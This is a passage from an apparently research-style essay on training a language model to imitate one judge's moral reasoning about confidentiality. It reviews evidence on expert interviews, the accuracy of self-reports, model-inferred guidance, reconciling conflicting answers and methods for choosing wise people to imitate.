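In the knowledge audit, another of Hoffman's methods, the interviewer asks about particular kinds of experience instead of going through one case. For example, the interviewer might ask about a time when the expert's judgement conflicted with the data, or when the expert noticed a problem that others had missed. The interviewer could ask the judge about a time when she felt uneasy about a disclosure that the rules allowed.

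Prompting of this kind recovers steps that experts leave out. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (2014) studied three experts teaching an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. It compared what they said with a full list of the steps, which three other surgeons helped to produce. On average, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In a later interview they described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it.

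Even with prompting, a third of the steps were missing. In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, a course description, Yates, Feldon and Clark say that experts usually leave out about 70% of the decisions in any complex task. That claim seems too general to rest on evidence like the surgical study, which had three teachers and only five decisions on its list. Some of the steps counted as omissions may also have been ones that a teacher did not use, though other surgeons had listed them. This problem is much worse with a moral question, because no panel of other judges could list the steps that this judge ought to have mentioned, whereas surgeons can mostly agree on how to open an airway.

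### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

More detail from the judge won't help if she is making it up. The best-known case against trusting people's explanations is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they set out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

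In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some chosen to bring other words to mind. Learning "ocean" with "moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to name Tide when later asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

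Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their responses by asking what would plausibly cause them, rather than by looking back at what happened in their minds. Such explanations are right when the real cause is also a plausible one. They cite research by Latané and Darley on whether bystanders help someone in distress, which is closer to the judge's subject than the stocking experiment is. People were less likely to help when others were present, but they denied that the others had influenced them, however the researchers asked. People who only heard the experiments described also wrongly predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

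That last result is a problem for imitation, because if the judge explains her verdict by working out what would plausibly lead somebody to it, a language model could have written the explanation without her. What she wrote would add text to the training data but little information about her.

The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And the factor the researchers varied may not have been the main cause of a person's choice. If a student named Tide partly because of the word pair and partly because there was a box of it at home, "my mother uses it" is a good reason.

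Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies had asked for things nobody could have remembered. A person who saw only one arrangement of the stockings can't recall how they would have chosen from another. Many of the questions could also be answered by guessing, which takes less effort than searching one's memory, and they often came after the relevant thoughts had faded. People report their thoughts much more accurately during a task. In one card-sorting experiment, participants stated their rule on each trial, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. But sorting cards is far simpler than deciding whether to break a promise, and people who have just announced a rule have good reason to follow it.

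The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to, what they plan, how they evaluate things and often the intermediate results of their thinking. They also say that their studies don't rule out accurate reports from people interrupted in the middle of a decision. Ericsson and Simon accept that people asked for causes will often invent them. On either account, the judge can tell the trainers that she thought about whether the disease was treatable, but she may be wrong about whether that decided her verdict.

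Recent evidence is more favourable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to choose between options that differed in several ways, such as rental homes, and then to say how they thought they had chosen. The researchers inferred from the choices which process each person had used. Over five studies, participants' reports were often highly accurate, and more so than a group of decision scientists had predicted. But accuracy varied considerably between people, so a project can't assume that its own subject's reports will be accurate.

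The trainers can check the judge in much the same way. She has said she would keep quiet if the disease were untreatable, so they can ask her about a patient whose disease is. For ten facts she calls decisive, they would write ten pairs of cases, each pair differing only in one of those facts. The 20 questions would take two hours. If she normally repeats eight answers in ten and the facts make no difference to her, about two of the ten pairs should get different verdicts by chance. Chance would produce six or more such pairs less than 1% of the time. It would be best to ask both versions of each case, some weeks apart, before asking for any reasons, because otherwise she might change her verdict only to be consistent with what she had said.

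### Letting a model infer the reasoning

If people are poor at explaining what they do well, a language model might explain it better by studying their answers. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used 700 short extracts from online lessons with children in the first to fifth grades, each ending with a pupil's mistake. For each extract, the team that compiled the dataset had included the novice tutor's original reply and asked an expert how they would have responded.

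That team had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and had turned the results into three steps, each with a menu of options: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is for. Cho and colleagues compared this guidance with three versions by GPT-4o. For one, GPT-4o described how expert teachers think without seeing any examples. For the other two, it first read 320 of the extracts with both replies. One of these two descriptions could take any form, and had eight steps in the version that the novices later used. The other was limited to three steps.

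In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to respond to 122 new mistakes. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each responded to five mistakes, using one kind of guidance or none. GPT-4o then graded all the replies out of 10. Each grade was the average of scores for usefulness and caring and, in the first study, for sounding human.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
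|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from replies, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, from replies, free form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

A model scored about 0.25 points higher with the free-form guidance that GPT-4o drew from the replies than with the guidance from interviews, and novices scored about 0.52 points higher. With the free-form guidance, the novices scored about as well as the experts. Cho and colleagues take this as support for the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

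The form of the guidance may account for much of the difference, because when GPT-4o had to fit its guidance into three steps, it did not do significantly better than the guidance from the interviews in either study. A list of strategies is also harder for a beginner to follow than a plain instruction. The free-form version included an instruction to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60% of the replies that novices wrote with it opened with something like "Good try". The interview version included encouragement as one option on a long list.

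Most of the gain was in tone. Novices with the free-form guidance scored 0.82 points higher for caring than those with the interview guidance, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either study. The right tone didn't require experts either. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general teaching tips from two college websites, its replies scored about as well overall as with the free-form guidance. They were less useful, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, but made up for it in their other scores. So what GPT-4o learned from the experts' replies seems to have helped pupils more than generic advice, though not clearly more than what the experts said in interviews.

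The grading is another reason for caution. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. The main results mostly held with models from xAI and Anthropic, but they reversed with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model that did best with the interview guidance. The replies GPT-4o wrote with its own free-form guidance scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies. That is good news for someone building a tutor but a warning for someone trying to imitate the experts, since a reply can get a better grade because it differs from what the expert would have said.

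The study gives the judge's trainers a reason to collect plenty of her answers before asking her to describe her method. The experts were also answering set cases on request, much as the judge does in her interviews. But the study provides little evidence about reasoning traces, because its interviews produced a general framework that nobody compared with an expert's running thoughts about a particular pupil. GPT-4o also inferred general steps from many replies, without reconstructing what any tutor had been thinking about a given mistake.

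A project could attempt that reconstruction with the judge's rulings by giving a model the facts of a case and her verdict, and having it write several different lines of reasoning from one to the other. A capable model can find a respectable argument for almost any verdict it is given, so the trainers would need to test each line of reasoning on other rulings that the model had not seen, and keep the one that best predicted them. The judge could then correct the reasoning they kept, which should be quicker than writing her own from scratch. But she would be reading plausible explanations of her own behaviour, and Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest that people accept those too readily. It would be safer to mix in some reasoning that failed the test, without telling her which, and see whether she rejects it.

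### Profiles of how a person decides

Trainers could write one description of how the judge makes decisions and give it to the model each time, instead of a trace for every case. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, tested such descriptions on 100 participants from Twin-2K-500. A language model read each person's survey answers and wrote three profiles: one of their background and beliefs, one of their decision procedure (such as how carefully they think and how they cope with uncertainty), and one of their values and preferences. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, then used the profiles to predict the person's answers to questions about cognitive biases and about which products they would buy at a given price.

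With all three profiles, the predictions were more accurate than with the full survey answers, by 1.27 percentage points for nano and 1.19 for mini. Almost all of this came from the profile of values and preferences:

| Profile added to background | Gain with nano | Gain with mini |
|---|---|---|
| Decision procedure | 0.34 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Values and preferences | 1.19 | 1.46 |
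| Both | 1.78 | 1.29 |

The decision-procedure profile did help nano slightly, by 0.59 points, on the questions about biases, where one would expect it to matter. Ye and colleagues also varied how far the profile-writing model could go beyond what people had said. Allowing it to infer more produced no significant improvement, which is mildly discouraging for attempts to reconstruct unstated reasoning.

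The gains are small and depend heavily on the pricing questions, which made up a third of the score. The profiles also came from standard questionnaires, and nobody had asked the participants how they made the choices in question, so the results may not apply to a profile that the judge wrote herself about confidentiality alone. Still, when Su and colleagues asked people directly how they make difficult decisions, GPT-5 cited the answers but predicted no better. For now there is more reason to ask the judge what she cares about, and how much, than for a general account of how she thinks.

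### When a trace is worth the judge's time

The value of a stated reason depends on how often it is the real one. Suppose the trainers again have a client-protection model and a public-trust model of the judge, each equally likely to be right. They ask her whether a lawyer may sell a living client's secret to a newspaper. Both models predict that she will say no, so the trainers learn nothing from her verdict. If she also gives a reason, and her stated reasons are the real ones 90% of the time, they gain 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. They would gain as much from a question on which the models predicted opposite answers with 90% confidence. The gain falls to 0.12 bits if her stated reasons are the real ones 70% of the time, and to zero at 50%.

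The trainers should therefore run the paired cases early. If the results show that the judge knows what influences her verdicts, her explanations are worth collecting. Otherwise, the trainers should use her time to get more verdicts.

Thinking aloud is worth recording in any case, because talking while she decides should add only slightly to the six minutes she already spends on each question. But ten full walkthroughs, at half an hour each, would take five of her twenty hours, which is enough time for 50 ordinary questions. Deng and colleagues found that follow-up questions did not make twins more accurate, which is a reason to limit walkthroughs.

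The best candidates for a walkthrough are cases where none of the trainers' models predicted her verdict. This suggests that she is using a consideration that all the models leave out, and the trainers might take a long time to find it by collecting more verdicts. Cases that users will often bring are also good candidates, since errors there do the most damage. She should give her verdict before anyone asks her to explain it, because explaining can change what people decide. For the 40 questions in the final test, the trainers need only the verdicts.

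None of these studies trained one model on a person's answers and another on the same answers with traces, which is the comparison that matters most for Leong's proposal. A project that had recorded its subjects thinking aloud could run this comparison without extra interviews. It would train two adapters for each person, one with the traces and one without, and test which better predicted verdicts held out of training. If the traces made no difference, later subjects could skip the walkthroughs and answer more questions.

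## Asking people to reconsider answers that seem to conflict

By the end of her twenty hours, the judge will have said some things that seem to conflict. She may have told the trainers in one session that a lawyer should keep a dead client's secret from the client's daughter, and in another that a historian may read a dead client's letters. Leong would ask her to reconsider such answers. He gives no procedure for this, but economists have tried several with people who choose inconsistently between gambles, and the trainers could adapt them.

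### Finding conflicts and sorting them

Some conflicts will appear when the trainers repeat a question in different words and get a different answer. Others will appear when the judge decides a case against a principle she has stated, or gives an answer that conflicts with an essay she wrote fifteen years ago.

Two hundred answers make 19,900 pairs, so a language model would have to do the first search for conflicts. Checking only pairs would miss some, because three answers can be inconsistent even when any two of them are compatible. For example, the judge might say that secrecy exists only to protect clients from harm, that nothing can harm the dead, and that the lawyer should tell the daughter nothing.

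*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated interview that tests AI personas for both kinds of contradiction. It asks ten basic questions about the persona's life, then 40 more, most of them based on what earlier answers imply, and then repeats the first ten. Another model checks each response against everything said before it. None of the eight groups of personas was as consistent overall as 63 people who took the same interview, and the two lowest-scoring groups were fine-tuned models. The trainers could run this interview on the judge's imitation without using any of her time. But Kim and colleagues don't count conflicting values or preferences as contradictions, because real people routinely hold them. The judge's trainers are looking for those conflicts, so they would need a checker with a broader definition of contradiction and should expect many false alarms.

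Once they have a candidate, they could proceed like this:

1. Ask both questions again some weeks later, with names and other surface details changed. If the disagreement disappears, don't raise it with her.
2. Show her both original answers in her exact words, in random order, without calling them a contradiction.
3. Ask whether the cases differ enough to justify different answers, or whether the answers should match.
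4. If she says the cases differ, ask how. If she says the answers should match, let her keep either one, change both, or decide to leave both alone after all.
5. Show her the result, ask her to confirm it, and ask for her reason.
6. Record one of the four outcomes below.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball offered people every logically possible way to change their answers, so that no single change would look like the expected one. Steps 3 to 5 closely follow their method.

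| Outcome | What the judge says | What enters the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One answer was a mistake, perhaps because she misread the case | The corrected answer, in place of the mistaken one |
| Relevant difference | Both answers are right, because the cases differ | Both answers, with the difference written into their reasoning traces |
| Change of mind | She used to hold one view and now holds another | The new answer. The old one stays only if it carries a date |
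| Standing conflict | She can't reconcile the answers, or can't choose between them | Both answers, and her statement that she is torn |

Correcting a slip doesn't affect her other answers, but if she has changed her mind, every earlier answer that rested on the old view may be out of date, and so may the questions that an adaptive program chose because of it. Whatever the outcome, the trainers should keep her original answers in a separate file so they can measure how often she changes them.

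### The daughter and the historian

Suppose the secret in the first case is that the client had a son outside his marriage, and the son is still alive. The judge said the lawyer should not tell the client's daughter. In the second case the client died in 1931, and the judge said a historian could read his letters to his lawyer. She has also told the trainers that a lawyer's duty of secrecy survives the client's death. Her answer about the historian seems to break that principle.

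Three weeks later the trainers ask her about a widow instead of a daughter and a biographer instead of a historian. She gives the same answers, which makes a momentary lapse less likely. They then show her the two original answers, and she says the cases are different because the son is alive and never asked for anyone to know about him, but nobody is left who would mind about the letters.

This looks like a relevant difference, but people's stated reasons are not always their real ones, so the trainers change one fact in each case. The client's secret is now that he lost a small fortune at cards before his daughter was born, and nobody alive would suffer if she knew. The letters now reveal that a living woman was adopted. If the judge gave her real reason, she should let the lawyer tell the daughter and keep the letters closed. If she does both, the trainers add the new answers to the data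 and ask her to restate her principle. She might now say that the duty continues after death for as long as disclosure could hurt somebody living.

If she instead refuses to let the daughter hear even about the card games, harm to the living can't be the whole explanation, and the trainers should record a standing conflict until she finds a better explanation. They would have recorded a slip if she had said that she overlooked the date of the letters, and a change of mind if she had said that she no longer believes the duty survives death. After a change of mind, they would also have gone back to all her answers about dead clients.

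The two repeats, the comparison and the two altered cases would take about half an hour for each conflict, so eight conflicts would use about four of her twenty hours. That is too much time for the trainers to spend on disagreements that arose by chance.

### How often people disagree with themselves

Most people give the same answer to an easy moral question every time, but not to a hard one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they described each patient by five features, such as the years of life the patient would gain and how long they had waited. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 cases came up twice in every session, and the researchers sometimes swapped the patients' sides and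 reordered the features to make the cases harder to recognise.

Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability as the share of times a person gave the answer they chose more often. Among the 52 people who completed at least half of the questions, stability averaged over 99% on three cases where nearly everyone agreed and between 86% and 88% on three controversial cases.

Let $s$ be the probability that the judge gives her usual answer. If her view has not changed, two askings will disagree with probability

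$$2s(1-s)$$

and the majority of three askings will match her usual answer with probability

$$s^3 + 3s^2(1-s)$$

With $s = 0.86$, asking her the same hard question twice could produce conflicting answers about 24% of the time, even if she had not changed her mind. The majority of three answers would be right about 95% of the time.

Both formulas assume that her answers are independent, meaning that she gives her usual answer with the same probability each time, whatever she said before. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, three matching answers provide little more evidence than one. If she is in a strict mood all afternoon, asking her three times that afternoon will mostly measure the mood. The judge will probably remember a story about a dead man's secret son, even though people easily forget a table of numbers about two patients. The trainers would have to space the repeats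 weeks apart and disguise them, but a heavy disguise might change something that matters to her.

Noise in her answers greatly affects which conflicts are worth her time. Suppose the trainers ask many pairs of similar hard questions, and her usual answers differ in a tenth of the pairs. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, about 29% of the pairs will show a disagreement, but only about a quarter of those disagreements will be real. If the trainers ask every question three times and compare her most common answers, about half of the disagreements will be real. Asking everything three times would take too much of her time, so they should repeat only the questions that have already produced a disagreement.

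People also vary widely around the average. On any one controversial case, between 15 and 23 of Boerstler and colleagues' participants never changed their answer, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. Someone with a stability of 60% who is asked the same question twice will give different answers 48% of the time, and the majority of three answers will match their usual one only 65% of the time. The trainers therefore need the judge's own figure, but it is hard to estimate precisely. If she answers 20 hard questions twice and disagrees with herself on five, the best estimate of her stability is 85%, but anything from about 67% to 97% is plausible.

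Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. On the controversial cases, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that people changed their answers more often when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. Close cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line, so trainers most want to ask about them, but the answers to them are the least reliable.

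Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, but those models had the advantage of training on data from all sessions. The small gap may therefore understate how much more people resemble themselves from one day to the next than they resemble strangers. Over half of the disagreement within a person may come from training on so few answers, since session models agreed on only 89% of pairs even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule.

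These participants were a small, mostly American group with nothing at stake. A judge who has thought about confidentiality for decades may give steadier answers, but nobody has measured this in people like her.

### Reflective equilibrium

Repeating a question can show which answer the judge usually gives. Many moral philosophers think the answer she would stand by is a better guide to what she believes, and asking her to reconsider is a way to find it.

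Nelson Goodman described the idea in logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion they refuse to accept, and they give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied this to morality and called the result reflective equilibrium. A person starts with considered judgements, leaving out any they made hesitantly, while upset, or when they stood to gain. They then adjust their judgements and principles until the two fit.

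The judge did this on a small scale when she restated her principle about dead clients. Norman Daniels would call the result narrow. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), he asks people also to consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and wider theories about matters such as what morality is for. This would take far longer than half an hour per conflict. The trainers would also have to choose which arguments the judge heard, which would give them a good deal of influence over her conclusions.

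Critics doubt that making beliefs fit together makes them truer. Peter Singer argued in 1974 that many ordinary moral judgements may be left over from abandoned religions or from customs that suited earlier societies, in which case a theory shouldn't have to fit them. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that coherence adds nothing unless some of the beliefs were credible to start with. A year later, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that some people would, after reflection, still accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of red. Their rule and conclusions would be in equilibrium but wrong. Daniels answers this kind of worry by saying that people can revise any starting judgement in the wide version, so they can drop one when they learn where it came from.

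The critics were asking whether reflection leads to the truth. That matters to anyone who takes the imitation's advice, but an imitation could match the judge accurately even if her considered views were mistaken. To make it accurate, the trainers need to know whether she would keep to her second answer. Rawls excluded hesitant judgements, and this is a more practical difficulty because the trainers select close cases, where she is most likely to hesitate.

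### What people do when they see a conflict

Gambles are useful for studying how people reconsider their choices because a theory specifies exactly which choices conflict. Under the sure-thing principle, people should ignore any outcome that two gambles have in common, but they often violate this rule. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people an argument against whatever they had chosen, then let them choose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, participants read arguments on both sides before choosing. Benjamin and colleagues call the results puzzling because people found the argument against the rule more convincing even in a problem where most of them followed it. The choices were hypothetical and the groups small, but later experimenters repeated the first test with more people and real money, and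 the violations persisted.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got a different result by asking about the rules first. They showed 110 participants six rules of rational choice as diagrams and asked whether they wanted each rule used to make choices for them. About 85% said yes to each. Participants then chose between gambles likely to make them break the rules. When someone broke a rule they had adopted, the researchers showed them the rule and the choices side by side and let them drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do nothing.

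There were 468 such conflicts. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of them, dropped the rule in 13% and kept both in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. However, people were no more likely to follow the rules they had adopted than the ones they hadn't. They broke the adopted rules 30% of the time and the others 24% of the time, a difference that could be chance. If the judge is similar, her stated principles may not predict her decisions well until somebody shows her a case where the two conflict.

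The result may hold only for simple rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment on one of the rules with 451 people. They found good evidence for only two of the six rules that people regard violations as mistakes. Under the first, somebody who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Under the second, offering a third option shouldn't change which of the first two a person prefers. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when somebody points it out. The judge's trainers should probably choose conflicts that she can recognise immediately.

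Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, with the same investments appearing in several formats. They then showed each student pairs of choices that conflicted, mixed with pairs that agreed, and asked whether the choices should be the same, without ever stating a rule. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

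These returning students removed the inconsistency in 46.0% of conflicting pairs and changed only 1.9% of pairs that already agreed. The share of possible inconsistencies they showed fell from 22.4% at the start of the first visit to 8.4% at the end of the second. One kind of inconsistency, which depended on whether an option that was no longer available should affect a later choice, did not become less common. Students may have thought it should affect the choice.

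The students' reasons match the four outcomes fairly well. When students changed an answer, they said in 46% of cases that they had made a mistake and in 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. When they kept both answers, they said in 57% of cases that the situations were different enough and in 25% that some of the options were equally good.

More consistent answers could still be a poor guide to what a person thinks, so Benjamin and colleagues compared each student's answers across two visits. First answers on one visit matched first answers on the other 68.1% of the time, and reconsidered answers matched reconsidered answers 72.2% of the time. But people who consult the imitation of the judge may want to know what she would say if they simply asked her, and the published comparison doesn't show whether reconsidered answers predict that better than first answers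 do.

All this evidence is about money. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 on whether people see their violations as mistakes, and notes that the main approaches involve some teaching or "preaching". Moral questions are harder still, because there is no accepted theory for deciding whether the daughter and the historian should get the same answer.

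### Agreeing for the wrong reasons

People may also revise their answers because they think the questioner wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested for this with six absurd rules, each the reverse of a sensible one. Only about a tenth of participants adopted any given absurd rule, but when their choices broke one they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit it 20% of the time. A follow-up with 500 people online focused on one of the sensible rules and its reverse. Participants changed their choices to fit each rule 31% of the time. Some of the people who revised their choices to fit an absurd rule were probably confused rather than trying to please the questioner, but their second answers were still no better than their first.

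The matching pairs in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment show that students did not change their answers merely because somebody asked about them, but they don't rule out social pressure. The screen for a conflicting pair told students that they had chosen one option in one question and the other option in another, which some people find embarrassing, however neutral the wording. Students gave "how I thought the experimenters wanted" as their reason for only 1% of changes, but people may not notice this kind of pressure or want to admit to it.

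Experiments on choice blindness suggest a further danger, that people may defend answers they never gave. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they hadn't made. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg did the same with a survey of moral opinions, secretly reversing two of the statements people had rated. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

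Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that people who accepted a false version of their own answers shifted their views towards it, and that the shift was still there a week later. The judge's trainers would not deceive her on purpose, but a language model could accidentally misstate her answers when summarising them. If it wrote, wrongly, that she would let the lawyer tell the daughter, she might defend that position and go on believing it. She should therefore see her own words, with the full case beside them.

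Expertise may not protect a person's moral judgements from the effects of the order in which she considers cases. Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people moral dilemmas in different orders. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they report that the order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, and that it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a serious problem for reflective equilibrium, since a person who fits principles to cases may end up with different principles depending on which case came first.

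Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether reflection reduces the effects of order and wording. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The effects were no smaller. Nor were they smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion about it. The study used only a few well-known puzzles and didn't show the philosophers their own conflicting answers, which might work better than general reflection. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a wise person's second answer is free of these effects.

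The trainers can take some precautions:

- Mix in pairs of answers that already agree, and count how often she changes those.
- Vary which answer she sees first.
- Offer no arguments for either side.
- Spread the comparisons over several sessions. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in which people paid a dollar to choose without a rule's help, they left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last, probably because they were tired.
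- Ask a disguised version of the question a month later, without mentioning the comparison.

The delayed question is the most useful of these because it tests whether the revision lasted. Suppose the judge revised eight answers. If the new views are real and she gives the same answer 86% of the time when asked again, about seven of the eight delayed answers should match them. If she only went along with the interviewer and has returned to her old views, about one should match. The eight questions would take 48 minutes. Revisions that don't last should not replace her original answers.

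### When both answers should stay

Some people who contradict themselves have no single answer to give, so a project shouldn't expect to resolve every contradiction, even though consistent data looks cleaner and is easier for a model to learn. Benjamin and colleagues also looked for students whose choices formed a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and invited them to rank the options. The returning students left 27% of these circles as they were. The most common reason was that they didn't know which option they preferred.

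Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person's answers can change while their views stay the same. Someone may consider the two patients equally deserving, for example. A project that kept only the answer this person gave most often would record their indifference as a preference.

Removing the minority answer also makes predictions worse. Suppose that on ten separate occasions the judge has considered the case of the bus driver who has started drinking again. She said six times that the doctor should tell the bus company and four times that he should not. If the trainers include all ten answers, the model should learn to give telling a probability of about 0.6, and its average log loss on her future answers will be 0.97 bits. If they keep only the majority view and the model learns a probability of 0.95, the loss will rise to 1.77 bits, compared with 1 bit for giving each answer a probability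 of 0.5.

Someone who wants advice needs more than good probabilities. A model that had learned the 60–40 split might confidently tell one doctor to report the driver and the next to stay silent. The judge, if she knew she was torn, would say so and explain her reasons for each side, so the training data should include her statement about a standing conflict along with the two answers. The trainers could give that statement extra weight so that the model usually describes the conflict and takes a side only when a user asks it to.

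Trainers who want both her first reactions and her considered views can label them separately, as Leong suggests doing for serious discussion, and prompt the finished model for either. But the 40 held-out answers should stay as she first gave them. If the trainers let her revise those too, the final test would partly measure how well the model predicts answers the trainers helped produce.

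## Choosing whom to imitate, and how being asked affects them

Every technique described so far assumes that someone has already chosen a judge to imitate. If the choice was bad, better questions and fuller reasoning will produce a more faithful copy of someone whose advice isn't worth having. Psychologists have several methods for identifying wise people, but different methods often identify different people.

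### Asking people whom they consider wise

The simplest method is nomination. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) asked people in the Austrian province of Carinthia, through newspapers and radio, to name someone particularly wise. The public nominated 82 people, but only 47 agreed to take part, even though the study asked for just two interviews and some questionnaires. Leong's worry that wise people may refuse therefore seems reasonable.

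The nominees scored higher than a control group on all four wisdom tests, but the groups overlapped heavily. On the Berlin wisdom tasks, the best known of the four, a randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen control about 65% of the time. Education may explain part of that advantage, since 38% of the nominees had a university degree, compared with 9% of the controls whose Berlin answers the researchers scored. The difference in scores was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for education and vocabulary. Some nominators also knew their nominees much better than others did.

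A more selective search may do better. An earlier study, *People nominated as wise*, tested distinguished people whom others had nominated. The older nominees did as well on the Berlin tasks as clinical psychologists, who had previously scored highest.

Nominators may also choose people who share their politics. After one appeal in Carinthia, researchers received nominations of people who had been close to Jörg Haider, a right-wing nationalist politician whom the researchers would never have considered wise. This led Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher (*Wisdom and value orientations*, 2019) to have 160 students fill in a questionnaire about their own values. The students then named the person they thought came closest to being ideally wise, and filled in the questionnaire again as that person would. The scores below show how much each value matters compared with the average of the questionnaire's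 19 values.

| Value | Left-leaning students | Their wise person | Right-leaning students | Their wise person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality and justice for everyone | 0.94 | 1.14 | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| Tolerance of people unlike oneself | 0.83 | 1.21 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Tradition | −1.15 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Caring for one's own group | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Both groups of students thought their wise person cared more about justice, and also more about tradition, than they did, although only 23 students leaned right, too few to confirm this for that group. But the two groups' wise people still differed on justice by 1.14 points, about four fifths of the gap between the students themselves. If everyone on a project has similar politics, the people they nominate will probably share those politics. Lawyers who believe strongly in confidentiality might nominate the judge because she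 agrees with them.

### Testing how people think

The Berlin wisdom tasks ask people to think aloud about a difficulty in an imaginary person's life. In one task, people look back and realise that they have not achieved what they once wanted to, and the participant says what someone in that position could consider and do. Trained raters score the transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria:

- knowledge of human nature and how lives develop
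- knowledge of ways to deal with life's problems
- attention to a person's age and circumstances
- acceptance that people have different values
- awareness of uncertainty and the ability to cope with it.

In the 2013 study, two students rated each criterion. Their ratings correlated between 0.47 and 0.72. This is lower than in some earlier studies, perhaps because students are less reliable raters than middle-aged academics. The total of all ten ratings was more reliable, with an internal consistency of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect.

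Glück and colleagues note that intelligent people may answer such a problem wisely but act much less wisely in their own lives. That matters less for an AI adviser, because its job is to talk about other people's problems. A more serious weakness is that people may give the answer they think sounds good. A capable language model could probably meet all five criteria without imitating anyone, so a person's high score does not show that imitating that person would improve the model.

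The other three tests were self-report questionnaires. On one, for example, people report whether they try to look at all sides of a problem. Wise people are unlikely to call themselves wise, so they may score lower than people who overrate themselves. Scores on these questionnaires had correlations of only 0.23 to 0.30 with the Berlin scores. At a correlation of 0.25, about one in five people in the top tenth on one test would also be in the top tenth on the other. The choice of test therefore largely determines whom a project selects.

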